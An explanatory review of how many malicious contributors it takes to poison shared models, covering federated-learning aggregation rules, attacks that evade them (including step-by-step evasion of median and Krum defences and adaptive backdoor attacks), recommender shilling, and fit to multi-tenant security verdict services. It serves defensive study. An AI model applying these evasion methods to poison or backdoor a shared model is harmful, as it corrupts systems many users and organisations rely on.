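# How many malicious contributors it takes to poison a shared model: evidence from federated learning and recommender systems, and its fit to multi-customer security services

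## How can one contributor change a model that many people use?

Many machine-learning models learn from people and organisations that have no particular reason to trust one another. A phone keyboard learns to predict words from what its users type, a film site predicts one viewer's taste from other viewers' ratings, and a security company trains its software partly on what its customers' analysts decided about past alarms. These people and organisations are contributors, because their data, ratings, judgements or model updates help train a model they all use. Poisoning means deliberately corrupting a model through what goes into its training. An attacker may be able to do this by joining as a contributor and submitting false information, without breaking into the company that runs the model.

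Researchers in two fields have extensively measured how many malicious contributors it takes to poison a shared model: federated learning, where the contributors are devices or organisations that train a model together, and recommender systems, where they are users who rate things. Both fields usually report the results as percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing how each kind of system turns contributions into a model and exactly what the researchers counted.

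### A round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning as a way to train on private data without collecting it. Each participating device or organisation is a client, and a central server coordinates them. Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
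2. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes, which changes the weights a little.
3. Each client sends back the changed weights, or only the difference from the weights it received. The data never leaves the client.
4. The server averages what came back, and the average is the model for the next round.

The average in step 4 gives more say to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

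Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over all clients in that round. This formula is an aggregation rule, meaning that it turns many updates into one change to the model.

Suppose the whole model is a single number, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 2.1, 2.3 and 2.2. The average is 0.1 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 2.3 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 2.22. If the smallest client returns −7.9 instead of 2.1, the average drops to 1.22. This client has a tenth of the weight, so the average moves by a tenth of any change in its number, and the formula doesn't limit the size of that change. To shift the average by 5, the client sends a number that is off by 50. The server can't see the data, so in the basic scheme it also has to trust each client's reported example count, $n_k$. Rules designed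 to limit the effect of such a client are called robust aggregation. In the next round, honest clients will train from the damaged model and probably pull it partway back, so the damage also depends on how often the attacker takes part.

The server can't simply throw out every update that looks odd, because honest updates can look odd too. McMahan and colleagues built their method for clients whose data differ a lot in kind and amount, because the data on one person's phone is a poor sample of the data on everyone's phones.

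A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors who may do anything.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides federated systems into cross-device and cross-silo types, which differ greatly in size. A cross-device system may have up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server picks between 50 and 5,000 of them for each round, and a given device will probably take part only once, if at all. A cross-silo system typically has 2 to 100 members, such as hospitals or banks, and most of them take part in every round.

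### Ratings and verdicts

In a classic recommender system, the company holds one table with a row for each user and a column for each item. There are no training rounds, and no clients do their own training. Some entries in the table are ratings that people gave on purpose. Others are implicit, such as clicks, views and browsing history (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*). Most of the table is empty, and the system predicts the missing entries.

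Collaborative filtering fills the gaps from other users' behaviour. The idea, as Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, put it, is that people who agreed with you before will probably like what you are going to like. Here is a tiny invented example, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
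| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Ana hasn't seen film D. Ben and Dev share her taste in the other three films and Carla doesn't, so without the last row, a simple system averages Ben's 2 and Dev's 1 and predicts that Ana would give film D a 1.5. The last row is a fake profile added by the maker of film D. It matches Ana's ratings of the other three films and gives film D a 5, so the system counts it as a similar user and the prediction rises to (2 + 1 + 5) / 3, or about 2.7. A second copy raises it to 3.25. Real systems usually give more similar users more weight, which would help a profile that matches Ana exactly.

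In practice the attacker can't see Ana's row. Lam and Riedl assume the attacker knows only broad statistics about the ratings and whatever else is public, and so tries to roughly resemble many users. They call an attack that raises an item a push and one that lowers it a nuke. These attacks are called "shilling" because the fake users act as shills, people who vouch for something under false pretences. In research on recommender systems, attack size is the number of fake profiles, usually given as a percentage of the genuine users, so an attack size of 10% means 10 fakes for every 100 real people, or about 9% of all profiles.

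Security services can work in a similar way. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft product that groups related alarms into incidents and helps the customer's security analysts deal with them. The analysts grade incidents as true positives (a real threat), false positives (a mistaken alarm) or benign positives (a detection of something harmless, such as an informational alert). Once a week Microsoft trains a model on past grades from the customers in a region, and every 15 minutes that model suggests grades for new incidents. If an incident has conflicting grades, the majority grade is used, and a tie counts as a true positive. Each customer organisation on a shared service like this is a tenant, and a grade is one kind of verdict, meaning a judgement that a file, address, message or alert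 is malicious or harmless. An analyst's verdict at one company therefore helps train the model that suggests grades at other companies, so a tenant who enters false verdicts is in roughly the position of the fake film fan.

### One attacker, three percentages

The malicious share is the fraction of a system that the attacker controls, and it depends on whether we count accounts, reports, or reports about a single item. For example, an imaginary service has 1,000 accounts for reporting suspicious web addresses, and one attacker holds 10 of them. In a month, the 990 honest accounts send 20 reports each, or 19,800 in total, while the attacker's accounts send 500 each, or 5,000 in total. One of the reported addresses is so new that hardly anyone has come across it. Two honest accounts report it as malicious, and all ten of the attacker's accounts report it as harmless.

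| What the percentage counts | Attacker's | Total | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors (accounts) | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Records (all reports in the month) | 5,000 | 24,800 | about 20% |
| Reports about the new address | 10 | 12 | about 83% |

All three figures are correct, but how the service combines the reports determines which one predicts the damage. If it decides each address by majority vote, the attacker wins on the new address with 1% of the accounts, but would lose by a wide margin on an address that 500 customers have reported. If it trains one model on all the records and weights them equally, the 20% figure predicts the damage. The 1% figure is a good guide only if every account has the same weight and the model pools evidence across many items.

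In both research fields, a contributor's share of the records can be much larger than its share of the accounts. In the federated averaging formula, a client's influence follows $n_k/n$, its share of the records in the round, so one client in a hundred may have far more than a hundredth of the influence. In recommenders, a real user rates a small part of the catalogue, while the fake users that Lam and Riedl designed rate every film in it. A tenant that generates many incidents can cause the same problem in a security service. The Microsoft system partly limits this by keeping at most 1,000 incidents for each combination of detectors and grade. Freitas and Gharib explain the cap as a way to save memory, not as a defence against lying customers.

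The third percentage is easy to overlook because it differs for every item. Lam and Riedl expected items with few ratings to be easier to manipulate, since ten false ratings outnumber two real ones but have little effect among thousands. Security work involves a steady supply of new files and addresses that almost nobody has reported on.

In cross-device federated learning, only the clients selected for the current round can affect that round's update. If an attacker controls 1% of a million phones and the server picks 100 at random each round, the average round includes one of the attacker's phones, but about 37% of rounds include none and roughly one in 300 includes five or more. A study that fixes the number of malicious clients in each round leaves out this variation, so it tests a slightly different situation from one where the attacker controls a fixed percentage of all clients.

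All this assumes that one attacker can hold ten accounts. Computer scientists call such accounts Sybil identities, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which distinguishes an entity (whoever is really there) from an identity (what the system sees). If a system can withstand a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad entity can present g identities, it can withstand only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. A service that can withstand 20% bad accounts can therefore withstand only about 1% bad customers if each of them can open 20 accounts. Douceur argued that without a central authority to verify identities, such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions. Shilling is nearly always an attack of this sort, with one person, such as a film maker, controlling all the fake accounts. We therefore can't infer much about the number of dishonest people from a study's percentage of fake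 accounts, and the practical question is how difficult or expensive it is to get another account.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

An attacker can corrupt either the training data or the update sent to the shared model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples or labels from which a model learns but leaves the training procedure alone. The simplest method is to flip labels, so that spam is labelled "not spam". Attackers who can't change the labels can use subtler methods. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the examples but every label still looks right. In model poisoning, a federated client skips the honest computation and sends any update it chooses, such as the −7.9 above.

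Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because an attacker who can send any update can also send the one that poisoned data would have produced. Avent and colleagues suspected that it is strictly more powerful but knew of no formal proof. They also noted that an attacker may be able to feed bad data to many more clients than he can fully take over, so data poisoning could involve a larger share of malicious clients. An ordinary contributor to a recommender or a service that collects verdicts can only poison data, because customers send ratings or grades and the company does the training.

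Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general. Lam and Riedl mention that a competitor might do this to make users lose faith in a recommender and leave. A targeted attack is meant to change the output only for chosen inputs, for example to promote one film or get one malicious web address rated harmless. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because a model that is wrong about only one address will still have normal measured accuracy.

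A backdoor is a targeted error that appears only when the input has a property or trigger that the attacker chose. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) divides backdoors into two kinds. A semantic backdoor relies on a property that occurs naturally, so nobody has to alter the input. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image model that labels all green cars as birds. An artificial backdoor needs a trigger that the attacker adds, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. This requires control over the input when the model is in use, which attackers have in the case of malware because they write the file.

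These categories overlap somewhat, and usage varies. Avent and colleagues, for instance, treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as the same thing, and they note that a targeted attack on a feature that every input has is in effect untargeted.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker's knowledge can range from seeing only a model's answers (black box) to seeing all its weights (white box). Federated learning tends towards white box, because the server sends the model to the clients. What the attacker can do depends on more than the share of clients that are malicious. Avent and colleagues also ask whether those clients can coordinate, how often they can take part, and whether they can adjust the attack as training goes on. The danger from a single malicious client depends on these assumptions. They expect one to be insignificant among a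 large population of phones, but to have a potentially enormous effect in a consortium of a few organisations.

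## What share of malicious clients stops a federated model from learning?

With plain averaging, one malicious client is enough to stop a federated model from learning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number and adds up the results, which includes the ordinary average and federated averaging.

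Suppose the server computes $\lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$, where $V_i$ is the update from client $i$. An attacker who controls client $n$ and wants the result to be $U$ only has to solve for his own update:

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

The attacker's update cancels the honest updates and makes the aggregate equal $U$. In a plain average, every weight $\lambda_i$ is $1/n$, so the attacker sends $nU$ minus the sum of the honest updates. Suppose the model is a single number and nine honest clients each send 1. To make the average −5, the attacker sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59, which gives (9 − 59) / 10 = −5.

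To make the average exactly −5, the attacker has to know what the other nine clients sent. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients know this, know the aggregation rule, and can work together. Without knowing the other updates, he can still move the average as far as he likes, but not to an exact value. However, a −59 among nine 1s is very easy to notice, and the median of the ten numbers is still 1. Much of the later research is therefore about rules that behave more like a median, and about attackers who avoid sending such obvious outliers.

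Much of this work comes from ordinary distributed training, where one company splits a job over many machines, called "workers" rather than clients. Each machine gets a random portion of the same data, so honest updates differ only by chance. Federated clients have their own data, which matters a lot because their honest updates can then differ by more than chance.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

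An update in these papers is usually a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight. The server uses each number to work out which way to move that weight, and how far, to reduce the error on the client's data.

The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately. The server sorts the $n$ values it received for that weight and keeps the middle one. If more than half the clients are honest, the middle value always lies within the range of the honest values, no matter how extreme the others are.

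The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. The server drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values and averages the rest, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients the method is meant to withstand. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes two variants that instead average the $n - m$ or the $n - 2m$ values nearest to the median.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's whole update:

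1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update, adding up the squared differences over all the weights.
2. It keeps only the $n - f - 2$ smallest of these distances, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand, and adds them up. The total is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

In symbols, the score is

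$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $i \to j$ means that $V_j$ is among the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $V_i$.

Krum leaves out the most distant updates when scoring each one because otherwise two attackers could collude. Suppose eight honest clients send 1, one attacker sends −89, and the other sends −9, which is the average of all ten numbers. If the server added up each update's squared distances to all the others, each honest update would score 8,200 and the −9 would score 7,200, so the server would choose the −9 for having the lowest score. With $f = 2$, Krum adds up only the six smallest squared distances, so the honest updates score 0 and the −9 scores 600.

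In a less artificial case with five clients, four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth is an attacker and sends −20.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all five and divides by 5 | −3.12 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops −20 and 1.5, averages the rest | 0.97 |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | Scores each value by its two nearest neighbours | 1.0 (score 0.05) |

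All three robust rules come close to 1.1, but none reaches it, because they also discard or discount the honest value of 1.5. With four similar clients, this adds almost no error.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if $2f + 2 < n$, which allows 3 malicious clients out of 10, or 48 out of 100. The share approaches a half as the number of clients grows, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *Brief Announcement*, accordingly say that Krum can handle asymptotically up to half. But the proof needs a second condition, which concerns how much the honest updates scatter:

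$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n - 2f - 2}\right)}$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and $g$. Putting numbers into the formula shows how demanding the guarantee becomes as the malicious share rises:

| Clients | Malicious | $\eta$ | Scatter must stay below this share of the gradient's length |
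|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.8 | 21% |
| 10 | 3 | 9.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 20 | 36 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 48 | 346 | 0.3% |

Krum may still work when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the proof covers 48 malicious clients in 100 only if the honest clients' gradients are almost identical. Clients can reduce the scatter in their gradients by averaging over more examples. The scatter falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many. The condition also gets harder to meet as training goes on, because gradients get shorter as the model approaches its best version.

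### Why no rule can tolerate half

Suppose five of ten clients send 0 and the other five send 10. If the first five are honest, the right answer is 0, and if the last five are honest, it is 10. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases and can't tell from them which clients are lying, so any rule that uses only the updates gives the same answer in both. That answer is wrong by at least 5 in one of the cases, or by at least 500,000 if the last five clients send a million instead of 10.

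The same argument gives a minimum error when fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients send −1, 60 send 0 and 20 send 1, and the server knows that 20 are malicious but not which ones. If the clients sending −1 are malicious, the honest average is 0.25. If those sending 1 are malicious, it is −0.25. The server's best answer is 0, which is off by 0.25 in either case. The squared error is therefore 0.0625, a third of the variance among the honest clients (0.1875).

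With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, that ratio becomes $f/(n-2f)$. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that, in the worst case, the squared error of every robust rule is at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest spread. For 100 clients, the ratio is 0.125 with 10 malicious, 0.33 with 20, 2 with 40 and 24.5 with 49.

The rules people use don't achieve this minimum. By the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues, Krum's worst case for 20 malicious clients in 100 is between 1.6 and 7.8 times the honest spread. MultiKrum is a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates instead of using only one. When it averages the best 80, its worst case is between 1.3 and 4.4 times the honest spread. Practitioners have tended to prefer MultiKrum, but Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that it is robust.

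### When honest clients differ

All of these error bounds are multiples of the spread among honest clients, so the guarantees weaken as those clients differ more. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example. Suppose there is an odd number of clients, and about half hold the value −1 while the others hold +1. The true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum each return −1 or +1, even with no attacker. Now suppose five honest clients hold −1, five hold +1, and one attacker joins them. The attacker can set the median to −1 or +1 by sending that value, and either value looks normal.

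Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The first test had 20 clients and no attackers, but the clients had different data and some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached only 80.4%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned to recognize the two or three most common digits and almost none of the others.

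In the second test, 5 of 25 clients were malicious, and all five copied the update of one honest client. This "mimic" attack gives that client's data far too much influence. The server can't filter out the copies without also filtering out the honest client's identical update. The table gives the percentage accuracy in both tests.

| Rule | No attackers, different data | 20% mimics, similar data | 20% mimics, different data | 20% mimics, different data, with bucketing |
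|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average and limits how far any single update can move the result from that guess.

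In the first row, the plain average did much better than Krum, even though a single client can set the average to anything, because copying an honest update barely moves an average. The best rule therefore depends on the attack, and a designer who tested only against extreme values like −59 would greatly overrate Krum.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which resemble one another more than the original updates do. However, one malicious client contaminates its whole group. If 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, are split into 13 groups of at most two, the attackers can contaminate 5 groups, raising the malicious share from 20% to as much as 38%. The proof for Krum with bucketing only covers a malicious share below 25%, which may partly explain why Krum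 recovered so little in the table.

Centred clipping did best, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. But the server has to limit how far each update can move the model, and the right limit depends on how much honest clients differ, which changes during training. The existing proof covers malicious shares of up to 10%, so the good result at 20% is an experimental finding.

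They also proved that some of the damage is unavoidable, because the server can't distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. In the worst case, the model's error is at least on the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share of clients and $\zeta^2$ is the variance among honest clients' gradients. More training doesn't lower this minimum.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, went further and showed that differences between honest clients also lower the share at which robustness fails completely. They call this share the breakdown point. They measure the differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

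$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}} \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}} \rVert^2$$

The left side is the average squared difference between each honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, $\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}$. The $G^2$ part is a fixed amount of disagreement that can remain even when the model is as good as it can be. The $B^2$ part grows with the average gradient, so it is largest while the model still has a lot to learn. For example, if half the honest clients have a gradient of 2 for some weight and the other half have 0, the average is 1 and the average squared difference is also 1, which corresponds to $B^2 = 1$ with no fixed part.

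No algorithm can then guarantee a bounded error for all such problems unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

This gives the familiar limit of one half when $B = 0$, a third when $B^2 = 1$, a quarter when $B^2 = 2$, and a tenth when $B^2 = 8$. The proof is a more elaborate version of the example with −1, 0 and 1. The server again can't tell which of two possible groups of clients is the honest one. A larger $B$ allows honest clients to differ more, until the best models for the two groups can be arbitrarily far apart.

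The error also rises steeply well before the limit. Allouah and colleagues prove that it is at least proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2)f}\,G^2$$

For 100 clients and $B^2 = 2$, the fraction in front of $G^2$ is 1/6 with 10 malicious clients, 1 with 20 and 6 with 24. Doubling the malicious share from 10% to 20% makes the minimum error six times as large, and at 25% no guarantee remains.

Allouah and colleagues trained models on MNIST with 10 honest clients and between 1 and 9 malicious ones. Each client had examples of only one digit, which is about as different as clients can be. The malicious clients sent updates pointing in the opposite direction, an attack called sign flipping. The server first mixed each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median. All four consistently failed once the malicious share passed a quarter.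 With 10 honest clients, it takes 4 attackers to pass that threshold, or 29% of the total.

This matches the formula if $B^2$ is about 2, but Allouah and colleagues could only estimate $B$ roughly for this task, so the match isn't a precise test of the theory. The limit is also for the worst case with a given $G$ and $B$, so a particular group of clients may be easier to protect. In another experiment, 3 of the 10 clients (30%) were malicious, and the 7 honest clients each held one distinct data point for a simple regression problem. Neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean trained the model successfully under four kinds of attack.

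Large models may help too. If a model has enough weights to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero as it learns, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such a model can reach the true optimum despite the attackers if the malicious share is small enough relative to $B^2$. The result doesn't apply when honest clients' data conflict, for example when two customers label the same file differently.

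### Attacks that look like honest updates

In 2019, Baruch and colleagues showed that malicious clients can do damage with small changes if they make them in many weights at once. Researchers working on attacks and defences had mostly assumed that damage required large changes.

Their attack on the median and the trimmed mean uses the fact that some honest clients always lie far from the average. The attacker recruits these clients, in effect, by choosing a value that they are beyond:

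1. He counts how many honest clients he needs to form a majority together with his own. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, he needs 2.
2. For each weight, he estimates the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values. He can do this from the data of the clients he controls, without seeing anybody else's, if all clients have similar data.
3. He finds the largest $z$ for which enough honest clients will probably lie beyond $\mu + z\sigma$.
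4. All his clients send $\mu + z\sigma$, which then becomes the median.

Baruch and colleagues calculate $z = 1.75$ for this example, which seems a little high because they divide by all 50 clients when only 26 are honest. We would expect two of 26 honest values to lie beyond about 1.43 standard deviations. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, the same calculation gives only 0.25, because the attacker now needs 16 of the 40 honest values to lie beyond the threshold.

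A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation can reverse the direction of an update, because honest updates can vary by more than their average. Suppose the honest values for one weight average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker can shift values in either direction, so his 10 clients send 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.025. About 16 honest values are even lower, so the median is roughly −0.025 and the weight moves the wrong way. None of the values looks unusual. If this happens in many weights and in every round, the errors add up.

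Krum has a different weakness, in that it can select a malicious update that is close to the honest ones. In the example with five clients, suppose the attacker sends 0.85 instead of −20. This value scores 0.025, lower than the 0.0325 for the honest value of 1.0, so Krum selects the attacker's update.

The attacker has even more of an advantage when the model has many weights. In a model with $d$ weights that vary independently, two honest updates typically differ by a squared distance of $2d\sigma^2$, because both contain random variation. A malicious update set to $\mu + z\sigma$ in every weight has no random variation, so its squared distance from an honest update is about $(1 + z^2)d\sigma^2$. For $z$ below 1, it is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. Sending identical copies also helps the attacker, since the distance between them is zero. On this idealised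 calculation, if 10 of 50 updates are identical malicious copies, Krum selects one of them for any $z$ up to about 1.27, a much larger shift than the 0.25 that works against the median.

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to fix Krum's weaknesses. The server runs Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2m$ updates, then takes a trimmed mean of those. Bulyan is meant for at most $(n-3)/4$ malicious clients, or just under a quarter. If Krum tends to select the malicious updates, however, the first step concentrates them. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, the server selects 30 updates, which may include all 10 malicious ones. Their share would then rise from a fifth to a third before the server takes the trimmed mean.

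Baruch and colleagues found that 20% malicious clients reduced a model's accuracy by 50% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photos in ten categories. They reported that the attack got past every defence of the time, including Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. A version of it can also plant a backdoor with little effect on general accuracy. The clients in these experiments all had similar data, which makes defence easier. The researchers point out that clients' data differ in federated learning, which undermines the basic assumption behind these defences.

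Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated local model poisoning as an optimisation problem and applied the attack to four Byzantine-robust methods. They then adapted two data-poisoning defences to counter it. One worked well in some cases, but they concluded that neither was good enough in general.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr followed in 2021 with the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes these attacks as balancing maximum damage against staying hard to detect. They don't need a special trick for each rule, since most of the rules look for updates that are far from the others in some way.

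In another attack from this period, called inner product manipulation or "fall of empires", the malicious clients send a scaled copy of the honest average with the sign reversed. If the copy is small enough, it doesn't stand out. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack gets past many defences and can reduce accuracy by up to 20%.

These attacks date from 2019 to 2021 and mainly targeted rules from 2017 and 2018. Defenders have since responded. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation on clients with different data, again with 5 malicious clients out of 25. They combined bucketing with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging lowers the standard deviation, so an attacker who can go a quarter of a standard deviation off course does less harm. The combination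 improved nearly every rule under nearly every attack. With centred clipping, groups of two still worked well in a test with 53 clients, close to 25% of them malicious.

### Newer rules and newer attacks

By 2025, researchers no longer treated the original rules as adequate for federated learning. Li and colleagues write that Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and Bulyan work when clients have similar data but are much weaker when the data differ, especially against subtle attacks. Many newer defences give the server extra information. In FLTrust, for example, the server trains its own model on a small clean dataset and checks whether each client's update points in a similar direction to the server's update.

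This changes the problem, because the proof that no rule can tolerate half assumes that the server has only the updates. In the example with five 0s and five 10s, the server could tell which five clients were honest if it knew that one of the clients sending 0 was honest. Outside information can let a system tolerate half or more malicious clients, but only if the information is right and the honest clients match it closely enough.

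Zhang and colleagues use this kind of knowledge. Their method starts with at least two clients known to be honest. The server projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, groups those that lie close together and uses the known clients to identify the honest group. A second round of grouping recovers honest clients whose data are merely unusual. They report that the method beat the alternatives whether the share of malicious clients was low or high, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a dataset for news recommendation.

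They also criticise how earlier work counts attackers. Most older rules need a fixed and fairly low estimate of the malicious share, but a malicious client can behave honestly for a while to gain trust and then attack, so some rounds may contain no malicious updates and others many. A server that always drops the 20% most extreme updates wastes good data when there are no attackers and lets malicious updates through when there are many. Some earlier defences sort the updates into two groups and trust the larger one, which goes wrong when a round has no attackers and when attackers are the majority.

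The attacks have also become more adaptive. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) presents an attack in which a malicious client doesn't need to know the server's rule. After each round, the client checks the new shared model for signs that its last update was included. If it finds none, it makes its next update look more like an honest one. Otherwise, it attacks harder. Against nine robust rules on two datasets, this raised the attack success rate by 47.07% on average. The goal was to plant a backdoor, so the result shows that malicious updates can get past these rules, not that they can stop the model from learning.

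Li and colleagues combined attacks on accuracy and fairness. Some or all of the malicious clients add random noise to their updates to reduce accuracy, and some or all falsify a sensitive attribute, such as gender, in their data so that the model treats groups of people differently. Existing robust methods failed to protect both accuracy and fairness, even when combined with fairness methods. Their own defence, GuardFed, did better, but it needs clean data on the server, which it extends with synthetic examples.

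These results are hard to combine into a single up-to-date threshold. Raj P V and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data among clients, attacks and measures of success, which makes the defences hard to compare. Studies also differ in what they assume attackers know. Blanchard and colleagues let attackers see every honest update and know the rule, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that the rule is secret. A defence that does well at a high malicious share when the rule is secret may not do well against attackers who know the rule and see every honest update. Neither setting covers an attacker who takes over a client that the server trusts.

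## How large is the damage when a federated system has thousands of clients?

Most of the experiments described so far had at most 100 clients, all of whom took part in every round, and the attacker often controlled a fifth of them or more. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, argue that large phone systems are very different. They tested attacks under conditions closer to those of such systems and concluded that defences that need little computation keep the model accurate, and that even plain averaging resists attacks better than earlier researchers had claimed.

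Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which lower accuracy for every user. These attacks can go unnoticed for a long time, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may not know that it could have reached 85%. The results don't carry over to backdoors. The researchers note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a well-defended system, although it has little effect on overall accuracy.

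### How many phones is 25%?

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to train its word prediction and has about a billion installations. Earlier research on untargeted attacks assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would be about 250 million phones. Some defences were meant to withstand 50%.

Buying 250 million phones at about $25 each would cost an attacker more than $6 billion, and he would still have to break into their operating systems. He could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by compromising a popular app. He would then have to hide from anti-malware software and Android's tampering checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with this much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing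 bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but he could probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

They therefore propose much lower ceilings on the share of clients that an attacker can control:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Ceiling | Out of a billion phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | To put bad data on the device | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
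| Model poisoning | To break into the device and change what it sends | 0.01% | 100,000 |

These ceilings are informed guesses, drawn from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, including a 2020 Google workshop. They also depend on the provider already keeping out Sybil identities. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider whose attackers can run millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning.

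The ceilings make little sense for smaller systems. In any system with fewer than 10,000 clients, the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning is less than one client. One malicious client among 5,000, for example, is 0.02%. A service with a few thousand customers therefore can't use these percentages to rule out even one malicious customer.

### How often does the server pick a malicious client?

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of large systems mainly to client sampling, which leaves many rounds without any malicious clients. If malicious clients make up a fraction $M$ of a large population, each random pick misses them with probability $1 - M$. The chance that a round with $n$ clients includes at least one malicious client is therefore

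$$1 - (1 - M)^n$$

| Malicious share of all clients | 50 clients per round | 500 per round | 5,000 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 20% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

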